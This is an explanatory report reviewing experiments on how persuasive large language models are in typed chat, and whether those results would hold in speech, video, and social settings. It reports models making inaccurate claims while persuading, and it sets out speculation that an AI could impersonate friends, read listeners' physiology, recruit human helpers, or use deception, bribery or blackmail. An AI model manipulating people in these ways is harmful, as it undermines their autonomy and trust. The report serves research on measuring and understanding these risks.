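# Whether text-only persuasion results transfer to voice, video and social settings: the objections to AI persuasion research and the evidence on each

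## How is AI persuasion measured, and what have the text experiments found?

AI persuasion is the use of an artificial intelligence system to change what a person believes, prefers or intends to do. Most of these systems are large language models, such as ChatGPT, which are trained on vast amounts of text and can converse on almost any subject. Researchers study how persuasive they are partly because a government, campaign or company could run millions of such conversations at once. Nearly all the evidence so far comes from typed chats inside online surveys. Critics doubt that the results transfer well to AI that speaks aloud, shows a face or acts through other people.

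In this report, the persuader is the human or machine trying to change an opinion, and the persuadee is the person whose opinion researchers measure.

### The standard experiment

A participant, usually someone paid to answer questionnaires, reads a political statement and rates their agreement with it from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns the participant to a treatment group or a control group. In the treatment group, the participant chats by text with a language model that has been given written instructions (a "prompt") to argue for a particular position. The participant then rates the statement again.

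Experiments include a control group because people's ratings change even without persuasion. People answer differently the second time they see a question, or after several minutes thinking about something else. An active control group has the same kind of conversation on an unrelated subject, so that the two groups differ only in whether anyone tried to persuade them. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average opinions afterward.

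In an invented example, eight people rate the statement "The city should charge drivers to enter the centre". Four then chat with an AI that argues for the charge, and the other four chat with the same AI about cooking.

| Group | Ratings before | Ratings after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive chat | 30, 55, 20, 55 | 42, 62, 22, 64 | 40 | 47.5 |
| Cooking chat | 35, 45, 25, 55 | 36, 49, 23, 60 | 40 | 42 |

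The persuasive chat raised the average by 7.5 points, but the cooking chat, which contained no argument, raised it by 2. The persuasive effect is the difference, 47.5 − 42 = 5.5 points. This is an average over people who moved by very different amounts. It does not mean that 5.5 percent of people changed sides, since nobody in the example crossed the midpoint of the scale.

Here the groups started level. Real groups rarely match exactly, so researchers usually fit an equation of the form

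after = a + b × treated + c × before

where "treated" is 1 for people in the treatment group and 0 for the rest. The number b is the persuasive effect, adjusted for where each person began. With thousands of participants, random assignment makes the starting averages nearly equal anyway, and the adjustment mainly narrows the margin of error.

Studies use different comparison groups, which affects how their results should be interpreted. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), an experiment with single written messages, the control group saw no message. Other studies have no neutral group and compare two AIs that argue for opposite sides. The gap between the opposing AIs includes movement in both directions, so it is roughly twice the effect of either one.

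### What makes a typed AI persuasive

The largest body of data comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they ran three experiments in which UK adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The headline sample of 76,977 counts responses, not distinct people, as *Science* clarified in a February 2026 correction. The methods section gives 42,357 individuals. Conversations could run from two to ten turns. Participants earned their fixed fee after two, but the average persuasive conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

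Hackenburg and colleagues found that a chat with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved opinion 2.94 points (41 percent) further than a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model. For the larger GPT-4.5, the advantage was 3.60 points, or 52 percent over the static message's effect of 6.9 points. A few months earlier, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had found in two US studies, reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, that messages that drew people into interaction were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues' result is the better guide because they had far more participants and could detect smaller differences. However, it does not show that the back-and-forth exchange caused the advantage, since a nine-minute chat also contains more material than a 200-word message.

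Models persuade considerably more when they supply more material. The researchers gave each model one of eight prompts at random. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Other prompts prescribed techniques from the study of campaigning, such as storytelling, moral reframing (tying the argument to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views at length before arguing). The most persuasive prompt told the model to supply facts and evidence. Its effect was 10.6 points, 27 percent more than the basic instruction's 8.3. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction.

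To see why, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims the AI made in each conversation, or its claim density. Under the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, against fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, and claim density accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect across all experimental conditions. This is strong evidence, though not quite proof, that the claims themselves persuade people. The study randomized the prompts rather than the number of claims, and an instruction to be informative may also change tone and structure.

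The models persuaded people even though some of their claims were false. Fact-checking, mostly automated and checked against professional fact-checkers, rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate overall, but accuracy for the March 2025 GPT-4o fell from 78 percent to 62 percent when its prompt called for information. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, however. When the researchers told one model to fabricate, it made more false claims but persuaded no better.

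Personalisation, the technique that has caused the most public alarm, added an average of only 0.43 points to an effect of about 8.5, and no method of personalising added more than one point. Some models received the participant's initial rating and written reasons, and some also received details such as age, gender and party. Model size mattered somewhat more, with each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model associated with 1.59 additional points. Adjustments made after the main training could matter even more, since two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.50 points. In another test, Hackenburg and colleagues had a second model score a dozen or more candidate replies at every turn and send the one it rated most persuasive. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, level with or above the August 2024 version of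 GPT-4o.

To estimate the effect of combining these factors, the researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations whose settings it predicted would be most persuasive. The effect in those conversations was 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 across all conditions. Among people who initially disagreed, it was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2. The strongest models in the study were at the frontier in May 2025, but newer ones have since overtaken them.

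### Persuading voters about candidates

People may hold opinions on a policy issue loosely, but they usually have firmer preferences between presidential candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* in the same month, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could shift those preferences during real election campaigns. Participants rated their preference between two candidates on a single 0 to 100 scale, exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for one of them, and rated their preference again. The AI tailored its case to an issue or personal quality that the participant had named as important.

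In the United States, 2,306 people talked with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential race. Afterwards the two groups were 2.88 points apart. The same gap was 10.05 points in Canada, where the candidates were Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre, and 9.94 in Poland, where they were Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki. Compared with their own starting points, people moved about 5 points towards the candidate their AI supported in both Canada (4.55 for Carney, 5.15 for Poilievre) and Poland (5.24 and 5.17). The 10 points from Canada are therefore not directly comparable with the 8 to 10 points typical of Hackenburg's experiments, because the Canadian figure is a gap between opposing AIs and Hackenburg's is a one-way effect.

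A shift on a preference scale may not change a vote. In the published reviews of the paper, then titled *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a referee objected that a partisan who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded almost nothing. Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. In the US experiment, the share choosing Harris rose by 2.13 percentage points after the pro-Harris conversation, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.41 after the pro-Trump one. The margins of error overlap widely, so there is no good reason to think that one candidate's AI worked better than the other's. Neither shift differed detectably between Harris supporters and Trump supporters. Lin and colleagues suggest that two effects combined here: the AI changed preferences mostly among people who opposed its candidate, and it raised the stated likelihood of voting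 at all among people who already supported its candidate.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a *Nature* commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025), says political advertising changes vote choice by less than one percentage point. The American result is notable by that standard, but advertisements have to compete for attention, whereas Lin's participants had agreed to a conversation and stated their intentions minutes after it. David Rand, one of the senior researchers on both papers, told Scientific American that a couple of points is "not a huge effect".

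It is unclear why Americans moved so much less. The researchers suggest that US voters had already heard a great deal about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, which left little for an AI to add. A smaller experiment in Massachusetts fits that explanation. It had 501 residents discuss a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, a subject on which few people have heard every argument. Among those without an extreme view at the start, people the AI urged to vote yes ended 22.7 points above those it urged to vote no. Strong opponents who heard the case for legalisation ended 14.8 points above strong opponents in a control group. But these settings also differ in polarisation, the number of parties and the design of the experiments, and one referee raised the first two as possible explanations.

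The two research programmes agree on the role of facts. When Lin and colleagues instructed the AI to avoid facts and evidence, the gap between the opposing AIs shrank by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland, more than half the effect in each case. Removing personalisation in Poland made no detectable difference. The no-facts instruction also forbade rationality, critical thinking and counterevidence, and a referee complained that such a prompt cripples the model generally. The result therefore shows that an AI persuades less when it may not reason from evidence, but not how much of the loss comes from the missing facts alone.

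### What the experiments have in common

Both research programmes used typed text between strangers in a single session, with paid participants. Most other studies of AI persuasion share these features. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, for instance, ChatGPT had three typed rounds to talk people out of a misconception about economics before they answered the same question again. Some researchers measure the effect again later, though the persuasion still takes place in one session. After about a month, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained in Hackenburg's first study and roughly a third in Lin's American one.

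This common design leaves open the question of transfer, which is whether a result found in one modality or setting holds in another. Modality is the channel through which a message arrives: typed text, voice, video, an animated face or physical presence. In assigned exposure, researchers give participants the message and pay them to attend to it, instead of letting them choose whether to hear it. Hackenburg's participants had some choice, since they could stop after two turns without losing money, but they had already signed up for a study and started the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear how far people would sustain long political discussions with an AI outside a survey. Vargiu and Nai add that outside the laboratory people meet competing messages and can ignore any of them.

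Participants in Lin's experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which Nature Asia (2025) gave as a reason to doubt that the results would hold in real political settings. Telling people that a message or speaker is an AI is called disclosure. An AI that passes as human might be more or less persuasive, but we can't tell which from these experiments.

### AI's effect and AI's lead

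AI's persuasive effect is how far it moves people's opinions compared with no persuasion. In arguments about transfer, this is easy to confuse with its lead over human persuaders. Suppose that in typed chat an AI moves opinion by 9 points and a skilled person moves it by 6. The AI's effect is 9 points and its lead is 3. If both then speak aloud, and the AI moves opinion by 11 points and the person by 12, the AI has become more persuasive but has lost its lead.

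The main results above measure only AI's effect, because neither Hackenburg's nor Lin's experiments included a human persuader in the chat for comparison. Other researchers have since made that comparison with experts. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI could out-persuade even elite humans because it can produce large amounts of information almost instantly. They infer this from throughput, the amount of content a persuader delivers per unit of time, and having to type puts people at a particular disadvantage. Changing the medium could therefore shrink this advantage without making the AI any less persuasive. An AI no more persuasive than a good canvasser could still persuade a great many people if it were cheap to run and people were willing to listen.

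## Why might text experiments misjudge persuasion in other settings?

Many people who worry about AI persuasion think that text experiments understate it. They argue that a typed chat leaves out most of what makes people persuasive in person, and that a future AI could speak, show a face and watch how its listener reacts. They usually conclude that text results are a lower bound on what an AI could achieve with these other channels available. Much of this debate has taken place on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and the risks of advanced AI, and on similar sites.

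### The lower-bound argument

The argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Speech, faces and physical presence carry cues that typed text lacks, and some of those cues persuade people.
2. An AI could produce such cues with an expressive voice, an animated face, and images or charts that suit the listener.
3. An AI could also read them. With a camera and microphone it could follow a listener's tone, expression, gaze and even pulse, and change course accordingly.
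4. An AI could choose who it appears to be, including its age, accent and profession, and perhaps whether it seems human at all.
5. An AI could recruit people to argue on its behalf, and could return to the same listener many times.
6. Therefore, the effect of a single typed chat is a lower bound on what the AI could achieve.

The claim is mainly about future systems at their most persuasive, though one forum contributor already talks to current models only in text because they fear gradually getting used to richer channels. Someone could accept all five premises and still reject the conclusion, because the premises show only that an AI would have more options.

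### Would the extra channels help?

The theory is most developed for voice. In *How the Voice Persuades*, a psychology paper about human speakers, Van Zant and Berger (2019) note that people tend to resist when they notice someone trying to persuade them, and that a speaker's choice of words often reveals the attempt. Using pitch, volume and speaking rate to persuade might provoke less resistance, either because listeners don't notice the attempt or because they notice it but still take a confident voice as a sign that the speaker believes the message. Van Zant and Berger argue that people hesitate to dismiss vocal confidence as fake because they think of it as spontaneous and hard to control.

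That reasoning may not carry over to a machine. A synthetic voice can sound confident about anything, so a listener who knows it is synthetic has little reason to treat its tone as evidence of conviction. The explanation works better if the listener thinks the speaker is human or forgets that it isn't, which may be easy to do. *Who's Sense is This?* (2026), a paper about using AI to make sense of information, argues that people tend to treat computers as social actors, and that even a notification like "You've got mail!" can make a system seem animate. It also points out that tone and format can change how persuasive a text is, so typed chat has some social cues too.

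Researchers can already test whether an AI benefits from sensing its listener's physical reactions. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people argue aloud with a chatbot in virtual reality. The headset measured heart rate and pupil size, but the chatbot received the readings in only half of the conversations. Participants wore the same headset in every conversation, so the equipment didn't reveal when the chatbot had the readings.

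Wei and colleagues treat these signals as ambiguous context rather than measurements of emotion. A racing pulse could mean that the listener finds an argument convincing, is annoyed by it, or is nervous about speaking. An AI that guesses wrong might do worse than one that ignores the signal. The researchers also told the chatbot to infer the participant's state and adapt its tone, so the experiment tests the readings and the instruction together. A stricter comparison would keep the instruction in every conversation but, in half of them, secretly replace the participant's readings with another person's.

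An AI can adopt a local accent or claim to be a nurse, but it can't easily become someone the listener already knows. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, point out that much persuasion by text takes place between friends or between doctors and patients, whereas their participants were strangers. An AI could impersonate a friend, as scammers do, but it would risk losing the listener's trust entirely if found out. Platforms that verify their users would also make impersonation and repeated contact harder.

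An AI with human helpers would avoid some of these limits, because the helpers have their own faces and reputations, but it would first have to persuade, pay or mislead them. Repeated contact could strengthen an effect, but it could also make people warier. Clark (2025), in the newsletter issue *Superpersuasion; OpenAI models avoid shutdown; weather prediction and AI*, reports one research team's suggestion that people may gradually recognise patterns in an AI's messages and grow sceptical, even without realising that the sender is a machine.

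### When is text a lower bound?

Suppose an AI can use text, voice or video, and write E(text), E(voice) and E(video) for the persuasive effect of each. If the AI is free to use whichever works best, its effect is

best = the largest of E(text), E(voice) and E(video)

An AI that can choose between text, voice and video can be at least as persuasive as one limited to text, because it can still choose text. This holds even if voice and video are both less persuasive than text. But it doesn't follow that voice alone is at least as persuasive as text, and a campaign that can reach people only by telephone has to rely on voice. Text results are a lower bound on that campaign's effect only if the AI gains at least as much persuasiveness from speaking as it loses.

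A persuader also can't always use the best channel, because people often decide for themselves whether to take a call, watch a video or read a message, and the persuader may not know in advance which would work best. If it did know, the gain could be large. Suppose that text moves everyone by 6 points, while voice moves half of people by 10 points and the other half by 1. Voice averages 5.5 points, so an experiment would show it to be slightly worse than text. An AI that could tell the two halves apart would speak to the first and write to the second, for an average of 8 points. A comparison of averages can therefore miss some of what a selective persuader could do. It is unclear whether an AI could sort people this well, and in typed chat, personalising the arguments has added very little.

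Speech is slower than text, so a spoken conversation may fit in fewer claims. A 300-word reply that appears on a screen almost at once takes about two minutes to say aloud at an ordinary 150 words a minute. In the typed experiments of Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. If that relationship were causal and also held for speech, a spoken conversation with ten fewer claims would lose about 3 points, and the voice would have to add more than 3 for speech to persuade more than text. This also makes a fair test harder to design. Holding the length of the conversation constant puts speech at a disadvantage because it is slower, while holding the number of words constant removes that disadvantage but takes more of the listener's time.

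Adding a face might make the AI seem more trustworthy, or it might add nothing because the voice has already made the speaker seem human. The Association for Psychological Science's *Hearing an Opinion Spoken Aloud Humanizes the Person Behind It* raises this second possibility. An almost-human face might even make the AI less persuasive by unsettling people (the "uncanny valley" effect) and reminding them that they are talking to a machine. Wei and colleagues left out an avatar, a computer-generated face or body that speaks for an AI, because people make social judgements about such figures that would add noise to the experiment. Anyone who expects a face to do much of the persuading would want to measure those judgements.

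Researchers who acknowledge that they studied only text tend not to predict whether their results overstate or understate persuasion in other settings. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), a study of conformity in typed group chats, says only that results might differ with voice or avatars. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say that humans may be more or less persuasive in speech or face to face, where rapport and standing could matter more. This caveat is about AI's advantage over human persuaders, not about how persuasive AI itself is.

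### The dispute over superhuman persuasion

Forum discussions often mix up the question of channels with the larger question of whether an AI could become vastly more persuasive than any human. People who argue about "superhuman persuasion" or "superpersuasion" often mean different things by it. In the comments on *the three ai pills*, a LessWrong post, one person says they spent a year and a half thinking the idea made no sense without hypnosis or drugs, because they were imagining "normal talking but magically I agree with the AI". A friend then explained that blackmail, bribery and deception count as well. Superhuman persuasion is much easier to believe in on this broad definition, but we can learn much less about it from experiments on conversation, since no survey measures an AI's ability to bribe people.

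Sceptics doubt the narrower version, in which talk alone is enough to persuade. They argue that history offers few clear examples of extraordinary persuasion. Famous politicians typically rose to power once or twice, in circumstances that suited them, and nobody has shown that they could have done it elsewhere. Hypnosis works mostly on people who want it to. Salespeople succeed largely by finding the right customers and making many attempts. If persuasion depends this much on timing and audience, even a very intelligent persuader may soon reach a limit.

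Another commenter on *the three ai pills* replies that unusually effective salespeople, politicians and cult leaders plainly exist. The commenter argues that each may fail with most people, but most people are susceptible to someone, so an AI that could draw on all their styles would succeed far more often than any single human. This applies the reasoning from the text and voice example to styles, and it likewise assumes that the AI can tell who will respond to which one. It also assumes that a style works without the person behind it. A cult leader's hold over followers may come from living with them and controlling whom they see, which an AI can't reproduce by copying how the leader talks.

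The sceptics are right that historical examples of gifted persuaders are weak evidence that an AI could persuade almost anyone. We remember the persuaders who succeeded and forget similar people who failed, so it is hard to separate skill from luck. But a lack of clear human examples doesn't establish a limit for machines.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured persuasion at scale and made a small model more persuasive. One commenter in the same thread therefore goes too far in saying that AI persuasion has stalled since about late 2024 because developers can't measure at scale how persuasive a reply was, and so can't train models to improve. But the researchers' measurements come from surveys of typed chat, so a developer who wanted to make a voice or a face more persuasive would need new ones.

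*my brush with superhuman persuasion*, another LessWrong page, contains the broader objection that contrived studies, such as having an AI and a human compete to convince a judge, are likely to be "completely meaningless" as measures of superhuman persuasion. This is reasonable if the question is how persuasive an AI could ever become, since no experiment can rule out a better technique, but it is too strong for studies of what a particular system does under stated conditions.

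The argument that text results are a lower bound on AI persuasion doesn't depend on superhuman persuasion being possible. If an AI moves opinion by 9 points in text and 12 in its best channel, a text experiment would understate its potential by a quarter, and the sceptics could still be right that its persuasive ability is not extraordinary.

### The opposite objection

Text experiments may overstate persuasion because they pay people to take part. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that conversations as long as theirs, which typically lasted 14 minutes, are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. The cognitive scientist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, says that people have considerable "native scepticism" and needn't be swayed back and forth by large amounts of persuasive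 text.

The two objections can both be correct, because the average effect on everyone an AI approaches is roughly

share who listen × effect on those who listen

if it has no effect on the rest. Suppose a typed chat moves listeners by 9 points and one person in ten agrees to it. The average across everyone approached is 0.9 points. If a phone call moves listeners by 12 points but only one in twenty stays on the line, its average is 0.6. Here, text understates what the AI can do to a willing listener by voice, yet the typed survey's 9 points is ten times the average effect of typed chat on everyone approached, and fifteen times that of the phone call.

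The table lists the main objections and the direction in which each would skew text results. "Too low" means the text experiments understate the quantity in question.

| Objection | Predicted error in text results | Experiment that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Text lacks the cues in a voice | AI's effect too low, unless slower delivery cancels the gain | Randomly assign people to read or hear the same AI, once with equal time and once with equal words |
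| Text lacks a face | AI's effect too low, or too high if the face unsettles people | Add a face to the same voice and script |
| An AI could read its listener's body | AI's effect too low | Give the AI real readings in half of the conversations and another person's readings in the rest |
| An AI could choose its identity or pass as human | AI's effect too low if people discount known machines, too high if they trust them more | Keep the words the same and vary who participants think is speaking |
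| An AI could work through people | AI's effect too low | Compare people delivering an AI's arguments with the same people using their own, and with the AI itself |
| An AI could use groups and repeated contact | AI's effect too low if exposure accumulates, too high if people grow wary | Randomise the number of agreeing voices and the number of sessions |
| Typing handicaps human persuaders | AI's lead too high | Let both sides speak, or hold the AI to human speed |
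| People would rather listen to a human | AI's effect and lead too high | Let people choose their persuader, and count those who refuse |
| Surveys pay people to pay attention | AI's effect too high | Approach people who have no payment at stake, and measure everyone approached, including those who ignore the message |

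## Does AI's advantage over people depend on typing?

If AI beats human persuaders in typed chat mainly because typing holds them back, its lead could shrink or disappear once both sides can speak.

Until recently it was unclear whether AI was more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference between language models and people, but it pooled a small number of studies whose results varied widely. Many earlier experiments also gave the human persuaders little reason to try hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people to persuade. In their main experiment, 708 people took a ten-question quiz while chatting with either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. On each question the persuader had private instructions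 to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for.

Quiz takers chose the answer their persuader argued for 67.5 percent of the time with Claude and 59.9 percent with a human. The gap was about 10 percentage points when the persuader argued for the wrong answer and 3.5 when it argued for the right one. Many people would have picked the right answer anyway, so persuaders had less room to make a difference. Claude wrote longer messages than the humans, and Liu and colleagues suggest that it also expressed more conviction. Their experiment couldn't separate the effects of length and conviction.

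### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues conducted the most thorough comparison, running four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. They preregistered all four, recording their plans before collecting the data. The experiments included 18,978 conversations, 6,923 persuadees and 295 human persuaders.

The first three experiments measured opinions on ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy or legalise physician-assisted suicide. Each persuadee rated three statements about one policy, and software then randomly assigned them to a human persuader, a persuasive AI or an active control. Nobody told persuadees whether their partner was human. The persuasive AIs, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to supply facts and evidence, the approach that had worked best in the earlier research. Conversations ran for a median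 of six turns and 14 minutes.

The human persuaders came from five groups.

| Persuaders | Background and preparation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Members of the survey site Prolific | AI persuaded more |
| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament | AI persuaded more |
| Elite debaters | World championship debaters, with about five practice conversations each | AI persuaded more |
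| Coached elite debaters | Debaters who had practised with a coaching tool | AI persuaded more |
| Professional canvassers | 19 staff of a UK fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | Canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points, and AI by 5.9 points more |

The experts had good reason to try, because they could win bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers also earned £140 an hour and received the list of issues a week in advance. The researchers found no sign that the human persuaders tired over successive conversations.

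In the first experiment, nobody told the elite debaters how persuasive they had been, and people used to arguing before judges might not have known what works on a stranger in a chat window. In the second experiment, a coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. AI still persuaded more, so unfamiliarity with the task is a poor explanation for its lead.

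Uneven dropout could also have skewed the results. In the first two experiments, people who had talked to an AI were less likely to leave before the final question. The researchers recalculated the results using pessimistic assumptions about the people who left, and AI remained ahead.

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Persuadees received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6, one of 18 canvassers, or an AI that discussed something else. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Earlier research had found that conversations packed with information were less effective at prompting political action than at changing opinions, so the researchers told Claude to concentrate on what a donation would achieve.

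Claude raised the average donation by 17.2 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence. The difference of 10.8 pence has a 95 percent confidence interval of 6.4 to 15.1 pence, so there is little doubt that Claude did better. The ratio of the two effects is much less certain, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from nothing to 12.8 pence. Claude's advantage came both from persuading more people to give (6.0 percentage points more) and from larger gifts among those who gave.

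Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that gifts of less than a pound may be weak evidence about real donations. The objection is fair, because people were giving from a bonus they had only just received and had never had in their own accounts. Canvassers also normally meet donors in person and ask for much more than a pound. The experiment shows that AI's lead extends beyond answers on a rating scale, but it doesn't show that charities should replace their canvassers with chatbots.

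### Holding AI to human length and speed

The AI's replies averaged about 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds. To test how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues added a constrained AI to the second experiment. It had to write about 51 words per message and wait a randomly varied time, averaging about 92 seconds, before sending each one. Both figures were based on the debaters' performance in the first experiment.

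Language models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers changed the instruction every day to correct for earlier errors. They set each new target at

next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

where E is the debaters' average length, M is the AI's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations already finished. Suppose that 40 percent of the conversations were finished and the AI had averaged 60 words. The target for the rest would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words, which would bring the overall average back to 51. This method matched the average length of the AI's messages to the debaters', though individual messages could still run long or short.

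Limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. The constrained AI tied the coached debaters, so the unconstrained AI had beaten them by roughly 4 points. Because the researchers randomly assigned persuadees to the two versions of the AI, the drop is strong evidence that length and speed together caused part of its persuasive effect.

According to Linch, the researchers helped the humans and handicapped the AI until the two sides matched, so it is easy to read too much into the tie. Debaters without coaching might still have lost to the constrained AI, and ordinary people would probably have done worse than debaters with or without coaching.

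The constraint also changed both message length and delay, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. A short message has less room to present and explain evidence. A long wait might make people lose interest or make the partner seem thoughtful. Separating the two effects would take two more groups, one receiving short messages immediately and the other receiving long messages after a delay. The distinction matters for speech because a voice AI can start answering immediately but needs time to say 294 words.

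Participants' ratings of their partner suggest that losing information hurt the constrained AI more than losing rapport. People who talked with the constrained AI rated its arguments about 12 points weaker and felt they had learned about 12 points less. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only 6 to 7 points, and people rated the constrained AI 7.5 points more human-like. But people gave all these ratings after the conversation, and those who found the arguments weak may have rated their partner lower on everything else too.

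### Do the extra claims explain AI's lead?

The unconstrained AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the constrained AI made about 12. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that persuasive effect rose with the average number of claims across the human and AI groups in the first two experiments. A straight-line fit accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect between groups (R² = 0.89). The fit was just as close among the human groups alone.

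The researchers measured claims on a logarithmic scale, where each extra claim adds less than the one before, and going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. The R squared describes group averages, and the number of claims would predict the outcome of a single conversation much less well.

They then asked whether humans and AI would differ in persuasiveness if both made the same number of claims. Without the constrained AI in the analysis, humans were an estimated 0.9 points less persuasive than AI (confidence interval from 3.0 less to 1.1 more). With it, humans were an estimated 1.4 points more persuasive (from 0.1 less to 3.0 more). Both intervals include zero, so the number of claims could account for most or all of AI's lead. But humans made so few claims and the unconstrained AI so many that this comparison depends heavily on the curve having the right shape.

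The tie suggests that the number of claims isn't the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies a rise from about 3 to about 4.6. Yet they were about as persuasive as the constrained AI, which made about 12. The debaters may have chosen better claims or explained them better, or they may have persuaded people in ways that don't involve checkable facts.

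The earlier experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues contain a similar mismatch. When a second model picked the most promising of several candidate replies, the open-source models became 2.32 points more persuasive but made only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At their estimate of 0.30 points per claim, the additional claims would explain about 0.35 points of that gain, so the second model must have been selecting for something else too.

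Research on message length doesn't settle the matter. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) varied the maximum length of persuasive messages and found that longer ones were generally more effective, but both the persuaders and the persuadees were AI models. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with about 400 people, found that the length of an assistant's answers didn't predict how far it persuaded them. Length wasn't randomised in that experiment, and a long answer may contain few facts, so the result is weak evidence against the idea that more factual claims make an answer more persuasive.

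Liu and colleagues favour confident wording as the explanation, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested it on their own conversations and found no support for it either. The volume of information is therefore the best available explanation for most of AI's lead in changing opinions. The donation experiment did not include a constrained AI, so it is unknown whether AI's lead in fundraising also depends on volume.

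### What would happen in speech?

Speech would slow the AI down and speed up its human opponents. A rough calculation can illustrate how much this might matter. It uses numbers from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, who did not test spoken conversations or make this forecast, and it rests on five assumptions.

1. In a typed conversation the AI sends six replies of 294 words, or 1,764 words in total.
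2. A spoken conversation also lasts 14 minutes, and the AI talks for half of it at 150 words a minute.
3. The AI makes the same number of claims per word in speech as in text.
4. The constrained AI lost its 4.2 points entirely because it made fewer claims, and persuasion rises in a straight line with the logarithm of claims.
5. The sound of a voice neither helps nor hurts.

Giving the AI half of the time makes the comparison between the two channels roughly fair. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need about seven minutes to read 1,764 words, so the person being persuaded spends about the same time taking in the AI's arguments in either channel.

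In seven minutes the AI could say 7 × 150 = 1,050 words, about 60 percent of what it typed. Its claims would fall from 37 to about 22. The loss in persuasive effect is then

4.2 × ln(37 / 22) / ln(37 / 12) ≈ 1.9 points

where ln is the natural logarithm. The fraction gives the share of the distance from 37 claims down to 12 that the spoken AI would cover, measured on the logarithmic scale. The answer depends a good deal on how much of the conversation the AI gets.

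| AI's share of the 14 minutes | Words spoken | Claims | Points lost compared with typing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 1,575 | 33 | 0.4 |
| Half | 1,050 | 22 | 1.9 |
| One third | 700 | 15 | 3.4 |

The AI moved opinion by about 12.8 points in the canvasser experiment, so even the largest of these losses would leave most of its effect intact.

The fourth assumption probably makes the loss look too large. If the 92-second wait caused some of the 4.2 points, a voice AI that answers promptly would avoid that part. The third assumption is also doubtful. The constrained AI fitted about 12 claims into roughly 300 words, nearly twice as many per word as the unconstrained one. If a spoken AI were equally concise, it could fit about 41 claims into 1,050 words and lose nothing. But listeners might struggle to follow, since they can't go back over a sentence as readers can.

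At these high numbers of claims, the logarithmic curve is a better choice than a constant rate per claim. At the 0.30 points per claim that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated, the constrained AI should have lost 7.5 points, but it lost 4.2. The same rate would put the loss from making 15 fewer claims at 4.5 points, which is more than the logarithmic curve gives.

Switching to speech could change the word count much more for human persuaders. Six typed replies of 54 words total 324, while a debater who talked for seven minutes at 150 words a minute would say 1,050, more than three times as many. The AI produced over five times as many words as the debaters in typed chat, but the two sides would produce the same number in speech with equal turns.

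If the coached debaters kept their typed rate of claims per word, they would make about 15 claims instead of about 4.6. On the same curve, they would gain another 4.4 points. That gain and the AI's loss of 1.9 points would together exceed the AI's lead of roughly 4 points.

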